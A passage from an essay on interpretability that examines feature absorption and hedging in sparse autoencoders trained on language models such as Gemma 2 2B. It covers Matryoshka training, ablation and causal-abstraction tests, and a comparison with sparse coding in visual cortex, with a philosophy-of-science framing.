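As before, $u$ is the parent's direction and $v$ the child's. If the parent latent has direction $u$ in both encoder and decoder, its score on $u + v$ is 1, so it fires there. If it has direction $u - v$ in both, it doesn't fire on $u + v$, but when the parent occurs alone it adds $u - v$ to the reconstruction instead of $u$. With tied weights, the gap therefore causes reconstruction error that it didn't cause before.

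The researchers then made the task harder by putting ten features into nine dimensions, so that every pair of directions overlapped slightly. Tied weights still recovered the features, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect. Unlike an untied encoder, a tied one can't compensate for overlaps between features, which may be a serious drawback in a language model, where superposition is normal. At that point, the researchers had tried tied weights only on artificial data.

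### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for language models leaves the encoder free and changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each inside the next like Russian dolls. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

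$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard extra term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. A latent for "short" in an outer layer can't substitute for the S latent in the smallest dictionary, because that dictionary doesn't include the "short" latent.

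In the strict toy hierarchy, 5% of inputs contain both parent and child. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent. On those inputs, the squared error is 1 if the latent fires, since $v$ is left unexplained, but 2 if it doesn't, since both $u$ and $v$ are. This gap in the parent's firing therefore adds 0.05 to the average squared error. With an L1 penalty on both dictionaries, the gap also reduces the penalty by about $0.08\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.6. The original toy experiment used $\lambda = 0.00003$.

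Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048. They compared it with a batch TopK dictionary of the same width and L0, and matched the data order and other training settings. The table gives the results at an L0 of 40.

| | Batch TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
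| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

About nine tenths of the absorption disappeared, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took roughly 50% longer. Since the network and the text were the same, the difference must come from the objective. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such problems are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not basic limits of sparse autoencoders.

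The toy experiment is weaker evidence because it may have changed the sparsity control as well as the training objective. A standard dictionary showed absorption in a tree of features, while a Matryoshka dictionary recovered the tree almost exactly. But the Matryoshka dictionary also had an automatic control that adjusted its sparsity to the true L0 of 1.23, and the published settings list this control only for that version.

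We should probably expect the remaining absorption in Gemma. If the S latent and a latent for a common word such as "said" are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other, so nesting does nothing to prevent absorption between them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also warns that latents within one level can still be redundant or mix several concepts.

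### Feature hedging

Nested training also causes an error that the absorption rate doesn't measure. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features in a single latent. The paper calls this hedging because the latent represents two features imperfectly instead of one correctly.

Their simplest example uses the parent and child frequencies from the first toy hierarchy but has only one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only the parent. After training, its encoder and decoder each contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

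We can derive this fraction. Let the latent's direction be $u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta$, with the same direction in the encoder and no offsets. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the reconstruction error is lowest when

$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

is highest. This happens at $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or $\theta \approx 13^\circ$, where the child's share is $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$ of the parent's. The average error falls from 0.050 for a latent that represents only the parent to 0.038. Most of the improvement comes on inputs that contain the child. In return, whenever the parent occurs alone, the latent adds a little of a child that isn't there.

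A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing. The child never occurs without the parent, so adding the child's direction to the encoder never makes the latent fire on extra inputs. When Chanin and colleagues let the child sometimes occur alone, a high penalty removed the mixture but a low one didn't. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a higher penalty didn't fix that either. With two latents, the dictionary recovered both features, whether they tended to occur together or apart.

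Hedging is therefore nearly the opposite of absorption. It comes from reconstruction error rather than sparsity pressure, occurs when a feature has no latent of its own, and gets worse in narrower dictionaries instead of wider ones. Making a dictionary narrower to avoid absorption will increase hedging.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They looked at decoders because absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder unchanged. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly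 to link style sheets.

In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 had some. This matters for Matryoshka dictionaries because their inner levels are narrow. The smallest level that Bussmann and colleagues used has 2,048 latents, well inside the range where hedging was severe.

Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training trades absorption for hedging. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive amount, so they tried to make the two cancel out by multiplying each nested dictionary's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0 on the inner dictionary's loss gave absorption, a very large weight gave hedging, and a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. Because they started training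 from the correct solution, the experiment shows that training would stay near that solution but doesn't show that training would find it from another starting point.

One weight can't suit every feature. When a parent's three children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of its activations, the best weight was about 0.17, which still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. A real network has many parent features, each with many children that occur at different rates.

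In experiments on Gemma, Chanin and colleagues gave each nested dictionary a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one and trained ten dictionaries at each setting. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost of five levels a weight of 0.32, scored better than ordinary dictionaries and standard Matryoshka dictionaries on three measures, and absorption stayed low. Higher fractions improved a fourth measure, how well researchers can remove a misleading association, but Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain why. These results fit a trade-off, but they aren't a direct measurement of hedging in Matryoshka dictionaries.

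For perspectival realists, the trade changes which claims are safe. In a strict hierarchy, a hedged parent latent still fires exactly when the parent is present, so it works as a detector. But using its decoder direction to add the parent to an activation would also add some of the child. An absorbed parent latent has the right direction, but it can fail to fire when the parent is present, so its not firing doesn't show that the parent is absent.

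### Other changes to training

Another approach is to change how the encoder chooses latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Choosing a latent for "short" first could leave the S direction for the next step, but only if that latent's decoder doesn't already contain the S direction.

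Matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption by itself, as the toy hierarchy shows. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for $u$ and an absorbing latent with the unit direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. On the activation $u + v$, the first latent scores 1 and the absorbing latent scores about 1.41. Matching pursuit takes the absorbing latent, which leaves no residual, so the parent latent doesn't fire. With clean latents for $u$ and $v$, it needs two steps to reach zero error. If training allows only one step, absorption therefore still gives the lower error.

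A penalty on similar decoder directions would discourage the absorbing latent in this example, since its cosine similarity with the parent latent is 0.71. It would have much less effect on latent 1085, the latent for "short", whose similarity to the S direction is only 0.12. If the penalty depends on the square of the similarity, as is common, the penalty on latent 1085 would be about one thirty-fifth of that on the toy latent. A penalty strong enough to remove such small overlaps might also force apart features whose directions are similar in the network.

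Tang and colleagues propose a more direct constraint called feature anchoring. They choose some known feature directions and add a penalty when the first few latents' encoder and decoder directions move away from them. For an anchored S latent, this would discourage the negative term that causes the gap in the toy model. In a test with 1,000 artificial features, anchoring some of them raised a batch TopK dictionary's recovery of the others from 84.8% to 89.4%. This test didn't measure absorption. Anchoring also needs labelled examples to supply the directions, so it is least useful for concepts nobody has thought of.

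*Attribution-Guided Distillation* anchors latents without labels. It trains a Matryoshka dictionary, ranks the latents in its smallest reconstruction by their effect on the network's next-token loss, and keeps the encoder directions of the top ones fixed for the next round. After seven rounds, 197 latents were in both of the last two selections. In the main version, these core latents are exempt from the limit on active latents, so that limit, which still applies to the others, no longer favours keeping them silent.

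### Setting L0 correctly

Perhaps none of these changes would be necessary if researchers chose the right L0. If L0 is too low, a sparse autoencoder can learn wrong features even when the true features are independent and the dictionary is wide enough. Suppose two independent features with perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ each occur on 20% of inputs, so both occur on 4%. The dictionary has two latents but can use only one per input. If the first latent represents $u$ and the second $v$, the reconstruction misses one feature whenever both occur, and the average error is 0.040. If the first latent instead combines $u$ with about 0.24 as much of $v$, it reconstructs inputs with both features better and inputs with only $u$ slightly worse, and the average error falls to 0.031.

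This is the same mixture as in the hedging example, but here too low a limit on active latents causes it. With a third latent, the dictionary could represent the pair $u + v$ separately and reconstruct everything perfectly. The latent for $u$ would then be inactive whenever $v$ was present, so it would have a gap even though neither feature is a child of the other.

If the limit rises to two, the clean dictionary also reconstructs every input perfectly. The loss then no longer favours the mixture or the gap, but it doesn't penalize the gap. Similarly, if the limit in the batch TopK experiment had matched the true average of 2.14, a clean dictionary and one with full absorption would both have had zero error, and which one was learned would have depended on chance or the details of training.

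Under an L1 penalty, adjusting $\lambda$ until the average number of active latents (L0) looks right wouldn't help either, because absorption lowers the loss in a strict hierarchy for every positive $\lambda$. In the first strict toy hierarchy, the absorbed dictionary has an L0 of 0.35, while the true average is 0.40. Even matching the true average wouldn't guarantee that the right latents fire.

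Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so we can't test a correct L0 directly. But L0 doesn't fully explain absorption, which fell from 0.49 to 0.05 in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison while L0 stayed at 40. L0 also has little effect on some other errors, such as hedging. In Gemma dictionaries with L0 values from about 5 to 200, Chanin and colleagues found somewhat more hedging at very low L0 for batch TopK, but width had a much larger effect.

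### Splits depend on the objective too

The Matryoshka dictionary that removed most of the absorption also reduced the number of latents per first letter from three to one. If a gap is an artifact because it depends on the training objective, then the split between capital and lower-case L should be an artifact too, even though it doesn't mislead anyone who knows the labels.

The problem extends beyond dictionaries. Woodward (1989), in *Data and Phenomena*, observes that many causes peculiar to the detector typically help produce any piece of data. The photographs that physicists at CERN used to detect a new kind of particle interaction depended on the bubble chamber as well as the particles. If every such dependence counted as distortion, no instrument could provide evidence.

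Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about sparse autoencoders in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK latents can handle some concepts that aren't separable this way, but they work badly when some concepts need more dimensions than others, because every input gets the same number of active latents. They write that a sparse autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all". This is close to Giere's view of telescopes and scanners. On this view, dependence on the tool is a normal part of having a perspective.

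A perspectival realist could reply that some settings select what an instrument reports, while others change whether the report is true. The mesh size of a fishing net determines which fish it catches, but a fisherman who knows the mesh size won't conclude that the sea has no small fish. By contrast, a scale that reads 10% too high gives false weights.

The settings of a dictionary, such as width and the sparsity penalty, are harder to sort in this way because their effects are mixed. A larger width adds latents for more words, which looks like selection, but each new latent can also absorb the first letter of its word, so that it becomes misleading when the S latent doesn't fire. L0 and the nested sizes have mixed effects too.

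The reply works better for claims than for settings. With an ordinary dictionary, one latent's firing shows that "LIFT" starts with a capital L. With a Matryoshka dictionary, a different latent's firing shows that it starts with L. Both claims are true. But a reader who assumes a feature is absent when its latent doesn't fire would conclude from the first dictionary that "short" doesn't start with S, and from the second that it does. At most one of these conclusions can be right, so the objective has affected more than the level of detail.

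Changing the objective therefore helps find contradictions, but it doesn't show which side is mistaken. It can also miss errors, because it reveals only what depends on the part of training that changed. In the strict hierarchy with one latent, hedging was the same at every L1 penalty strength that Chanin and colleagues plotted. Someone who varied only that penalty would conclude that the mixture came from the network.

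### Built on the opposite assumption

A Matryoshka dictionary isn't a neutral check on an ordinary one. Its inner levels must reconstruct the full activation with few latents, so the loss favours latents that are useful on many inputs. The nested objective might therefore fill in gaps that the network really has, just as the ordinary objective might create gaps that it doesn't.

We can test this possibility with the strict toy hierarchy, because its activations could come from either a parent and child or two exclusive features, $u$ and $u + v$. A Matryoshka dictionary is trained only on these activations, so it would learn the same latents in both cases, including a general latent that fires on all of them. In the second case, the general latent would be the artifact, and the latent with the gap would match one of the true features. An SAE with tied weights could not distinguish the two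 cases either.

The nested objective seems to do little harm when features have no hierarchy. On Tang and colleagues' artificial benchmark, where this is apparently the case, a Matryoshka dictionary recovered 83.7% of the features, compared with 84.8% for batch TopK. But this score compares directions, so it wouldn't reveal a latent that fired on too many inputs.

Hindupur and colleagues argue that a dictionary's assumptions have to match how the network organises its concepts, which nobody fully knows. For first letters, the linear probe provides some independent evidence, since it succeeds on "short" without assuming sparsity or nesting. The Matryoshka dictionary's assumption is therefore probably right in this case, and its general latent is more accurate than the latent with gaps, at least about when the feature is present.

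Another example from Bussmann and colleagues lacks this support. In a small network trained on children's stories, one latent in a 300-latent dictionary fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with about 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and a general one that also covered it. Bussmann and colleagues say the gap hides that the network treats "Lily" as a female name. They may well be right, but the 300-latent dictionary had little room for separate names, and the Matryoshka dictionary's nested loss rewards general latents, so both would tend to group "Lily" with other female words even if the network did not.

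## What the network does with the absorbed feature

Two dictionaries can disagree about whether "Lily" belongs with other female words, and comparing them doesn't show how the network handles the name. The fourth criterion therefore counts a dictionary's description as distorted where it draws a distinction that the network's computation doesn't. In the Gemma dictionary, for example, the S latent (6510) fires on "sand" but not on "short". If the network handles the first letter of both words in the same way, that distinction comes from the dictionary.

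### Removing the S direction from "short"

When Chanin and colleagues ablate a latent, they add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to its output, so that zeroing the latent is the only change to the network's activation. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe but fires strongly enough to offset this. Zeroing it at "short" lowered the margin for the correct letter by more than 6, far more than zeroing any other latent.

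Ablating latent 1085 might have this large effect for reasons unrelated to spelling, because the vector it removes from the activation is large and lies mostly outside the S direction. To test this, the researchers projected the probe direction out of the latent and repeated the ablation, removing everything the latent contributes except its S component. The effect on the answer was no longer significant.

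If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to some direction, removing its component along that direction leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.12^2} \approx 0.993$ of its length. The second ablation therefore removed a vector more than 99% as long as the one removed in the first, so the size of the change can't explain the first result. The network's answer for "short" depends on a small component along the direction that the probe learned from other S-words, which means the network uses the parent feature inside the gap.

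*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts this result for one latent in one dictionary but is more cautious about the general absorption rate, which has no estimate of false positives. Every word counted in that rate also passed an ablation test, but Chanin and colleagues report the projection only for "short". For the other words, an absorbing latent with a cosine similarity of 0.05 might affect the answer through some other component.

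The prompts also ask for the first letter, and the solved examples come before the word, so the activation at "short" may already depend on the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network uses the S direction when "short" occurs in a story.

### Changing the first letter

If the network uses the letter latents, changing them should change its answer. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues chose two latents for each word, the one closest to the probe for its first letter and the one closest to the probe for a random letter. They set the first latent to zero and the second to its average activation on words that start with the random letter. They did this with dictionaries for layers 0 to 9 of Gemma 2 2B and measured how much the probability of the original letter fell and that of the random letter rose.

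With the best dictionaries, for layers 7 to 9, the new letter substantially replaced the old one on average, but some words changed completely and others didn't change at all. Success also depended on which two letters were involved.

Absorption could explain some of the failures. At "short", the S latent is already at zero, so setting it to zero does nothing, and latent 1085 still supplies the S direction. The old letter is then still represented alongside the new one, which could make the edit fail. Chanin and colleagues don't report whether the words where editing failed were the ones with gaps, so this remains a prediction.

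Editing worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 of about 75 to 150. Chanin and colleagues connect this with the higher F1 scores of the latents in those dictionaries. But in the early layers, F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50. Absorption falls as L0 rises, which might partly explain why editing worked best at a higher L0.

### A causal effect is not enough

Latent 1085 passes the ablation test as well as any good latent would, since zeroing it greatly weakens the right answer. If such an effect were enough to make a latent an accurate part of a description, the S latent would qualify too, despite its gap, because it presumably has a similar effect on "sand".

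*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a more demanding measure on artificial data with known features. For inputs with only one active feature, it sets the matching latent to zero and divides the drop in that feature's reconstruction by the average change in the others. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation changes the other features, on average, as much as its target. Without such an intervention, even a perfect match between a decoder direction and a true feature is only correlational evidence.

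This measure would still miss absorption. In the strict toy hierarchy, the parent latent fires when the parent is alone, and ablating it removes only the parent, which is the best possible result. The parent latent fails to fire only when the child is also present, and the test excludes those inputs. The absorbing latent would do worse, because ablating it on an input with only the child would remove equal amounts of parent and child from the reconstruction. With two other features unaffected, its ratio would be 3.

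Probes and ablations can also disagree about which latents matter. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that the effect attributed to an ablation includes a term for the latent's mean activation and a covariance, which can be positive or negative. When latents were set to zero, the covariance was the larger of the two in a substantial share of cases. A probe also misses the effect if the ablation changes only text positions the probe doesn't read. In Gemma's late layers, for example, ablating a latent at the end of the prompt could change the answer without affecting anything at the word itself.

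The criterion could also be too strict. The spelling prompt always asks for a capital letter, so the correct answer is "L" for both "LIFT" and "lift". The difference between the two L latents therefore seems not to matter for this task, but the network may well use capitals elsewhere, for instance to recognise names. It's fairer to test each latent against its own label. Zeroing the capital-L latent should affect "LIFT" but not "lift".

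Some splits might fail even this test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case in GPT-2 Small, where the task is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. At least ten latents shared a two-valued feature concerning the position of the names. They fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts, and the groups had no obvious meaning. The survey found no study showing that these latents have distinct effects on the network.

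### Predicting the effect of a change

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* ranks claims about features by how much evidence they need. A fairly modest claim is that a decoder can read the feature. A stronger one is that changing the feature alters the network's behaviour in the expected way. The most demanding is that an account of the network predicts the results of changes it wasn't fitted to. For a latent, this means that its on and off states should both correctly predict what happens when someone changes them.

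Causal abstraction can make this precise. Researchers write down a simple causal model, such as "if the word starts with S, the answer is S", and match its variables to parts of the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the main test, called an interchange intervention. The experimenter takes a representation that the network computed for one input and swaps it in while the network processes another. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose result the simple model predicts correctly. At 100%, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network, and below that it is approximate.

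Suppose we match the variable "starts with S" to latent 6510. Copying the latent's value from either "sand" or "short" to "table" should then push the answer towards S. But the latent is zero at both "short" and "table", so copying its value from "short" to "table" changes nothing. Copying it from "table" to "short" should remove the S, but this also changes nothing.

We can count such failures in the strict toy hierarchy. We assume a later layer detects the parent whenever the activation contains more than half a unit of the parent's direction $u$. The table shows what this layer would detect after we use the fully absorbed dictionary to copy the parent latent's value from one input to another. If the latent stood for the parent, the layer would detect the parent exactly when the input we copied from contains it.

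| Input that receives the value | Value from neither | Value from parent alone | Value from parent and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | absent | present | absent (wrong) |
| Parent alone | absent | present | absent (wrong) |
| Parent and child | present (wrong) | present | present |

Three of the nine swaps go wrong, whereas a dictionary with clean latents would get all nine right. But if we draw both inputs at random with the toy model's frequencies, only 8.5% of swaps fail, because most inputs contain neither feature. (This calculation is new; Chanin and colleagues didn't run the test.) So accuracy can be 91.5% even when swaps never carry the parent over from inputs that contain the child. To detect absorption, researchers have to report the accuracy for those inputs separately.

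The missing variable is still in the dictionary, spread across more than one latent. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also covers interventions on a variable that several parts of a network carry together, as long as an exactly reversible translation connects them. The toy hierarchy has such a translation, in which the parent's strength is the parent latent's strength plus a fixed share of the absorbing latent's. Using it to change only the parent would get all nine swaps right. Removing the parent while keeping the child would require giving the parent latent a negative strength, which its encoder could never produce.

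The description with the exception also passes the test. Suppose the simple model has two variables, "parent without child" and "child", and detects the parent if either is on. If we match the first variable to the parent latent, this model correctly predicts all nine results in the table. The swaps show that "starts with S" is the wrong label for latent 6510, but they don't show that "starts with S, except for 'short'" misdescribes the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and they count it as a strength of causal abstraction that it allows different descriptions for different explanatory goals.

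The projection experiment is more informative because it separates the parts of one latent. If the network represented the first letters of "sand" and "short" differently, we would have no reason to expect both to use the same direction. Yet latent 1085 affected the answer only through its component along the direction that the probe had learned from other words. A single feature for "starts with S" explains this result, which would be a coincidence under the description with the exception.

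### Is the probe only another perspective?

A perspectival realist could object that the probe isn't neutral either, since someone chose its label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly notes that absorption rates compare latents with supervised probes, not with the model's own units. It adds that we can't call latents that merge several features errors until we say what the dictionary was supposed to recover.

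The label determines which direction researchers look for, but not what happens when they remove it. If the S direction had nothing to do with the network's spelling, latent 1085 would have kept its effect on the answer after researchers removed that direction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes checking whether a neuron fires on the right texts, which shows only that the network encodes a concept, from intervening on the neuron, which can show that the network uses the concept. The study applied both tests to explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, the explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, and the interventions gave no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their explanations implied.

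Philosophers have asked for the same kind of evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, argue that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content.

An intervention may not settle what a direction represents. Williams and colleagues also cite Harding, who argues that one method of removing probe directions can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. In the spelling task, the confound could be sound, since most words that start with S also begin with an "s" or "sh" sound. The direction might represent pronunciation, and later layers might work out the letter from that. Words like "city" and "psalm" would help distinguish the two. But even if the direction represented sound, the S latent's gap would still separate "short" from other words that the network handles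 the same way.

Better controls would also help. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) tests the leading latent for each of the 26 letters on 416 prompts, half with the target letter and half without. It compares each intervention with equal-sized changes along random directions and along the directions of latents for unrelated letters. It also counts ablations where the latent was already at zero, so prompts where the latent wrongly fails to fire lower the average effect instead of being left out.

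The toy models also address the objection, because Chanin and colleagues chose the features and didn't need a probe to find out that the parent was present. But no later computation uses the toy activations, and these activations also fit more than one list of features. The argument that the gap is a distortion therefore needs both the toy models, which show that training can create a gap where the data have none, and the experiment on "short", which shows that Gemma uses a feature where its latent has a gap.

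We should trust a probe more when it succeeds than when it fails. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example in which two rare, independent features share one dimension, with activation $f_1 - f_2$. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, because they seldom occur together, but the best linear decoder explains only half of the variation in each. A linear probe could therefore miss information that the network can use. This doesn't affect "short", where the probe succeeded, but it means that a failed linear probe isn't enough to show that a gap is real.

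### Silent cells in the visual cortex

A gap can be real if the system under study itself uses a sparse code. Dorrell notes that neuroscientists have long used dictionary learning to model how brains process sensory information. One of its best-known applications is to the primary visual cortex (V1), where many cells respond to bars or edges at a particular position and angle. Some of these cells fire less when a bar extends beyond the region they respond to, an effect physiologists call end-stopping.

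In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell (2013) reproduced this effect in a simulated network. They learned its dictionary from natural images and required only that it represent each image patch accurately with few active cells. The cell that best matches a short bar responds most strongly to it, but when the bar is longer, other cells match it better and suppress the first one. *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities* calls such competition "explaining away".

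Each cell in the simulation has an internal state $h_i$, which changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dh_i}{dt} = d_i \cdot x - h_i - \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\,a_j.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $d_i$ is the pattern that cell $i$ represents, $a_j$ is the firing rate of cell $j$, and $\tau$ sets the speed of change. Cell $i$ fires at a rate of $h_i - \lambda$ if its state $h_i$ is above the threshold $\lambda$; otherwise it does not fire. Cells with overlapping patterns therefore inhibit each other.

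Suppose $u$ is the upper half of a bar and $v$ the lower half. One cell represents $u$ and another represents the whole bar, $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. When the whole bar appears, the first cell receives an input of 1 and the second 1.41. The second cell settles at a rate of $1.41 - \lambda$ and inhibits the first by $0.71 \times (1.41 - \lambda)$, or about $1 - 0.71\lambda$. The first cell's state is then $0.71\lambda$, which is below the threshold $\lambda$, so it doesn't fire. The two cells have the same directions as the parent latent and the absorbing latent in the toy hierarchy.

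But here the gap is in the system itself, not in someone's description of it. The first cell does not fire, and the cells it connects to receive no signal from it. A physiologist would be right to report this, but would be mistaken to label the cell "upper half of a bar" and conclude that the upper half was missing because the cell did not fire.

It is less certain how much of this happens in real brains. Zhu and Rozell used the same settings for all their simulated effects, and, as in recordings from cats, most of their 72 model cells showed little suppression by large stimuli and a few showed a lot. But according to *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, their mechanism covers only stimuli close to the region a cell responds to, while most of the suppression in experiments comes from much further away. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012) found little direct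 evidence that inhibition within the cortex plays a major role (*Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*).

### Evidence for a real gap in a language model

A language model could conceivably work like the simulated cells. At "short", a representation of the whole word might suppress the general S feature, and later layers might get the first letter from that representation instead. A sparse autoencoder trained on such a network could have the same gap as the Gemma dictionary, so only evidence from the network could tell the two cases apart.

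If the suppression were real, the S direction would be weak or missing in the network's activation at "short", and decoders more flexible than a linear probe would also fail to find the feature. The Indonesian verbs that the B latent missed may meet part of this condition, since a probe often failed on words that letter latents missed. However, the feature could be absent from those verbs without having been suppressed.

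To show suppression, researchers could weaken the component specific to "short" in an early layer, leave the S direction alone, and check whether the S feature returns in a later layer. They would have to look for the feature in the network's own activations, because the S latent could give a false positive. In the toy hierarchy, removing the child's direction makes the parent latent fire again because its encoder contains $-v$, even though the amount of the parent feature in the activation hasn't changed.

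Removing the S direction at "short" would also leave the spelling intact, while removing the rest of the word's representation would damage it. Chanin and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments on latent 1085.
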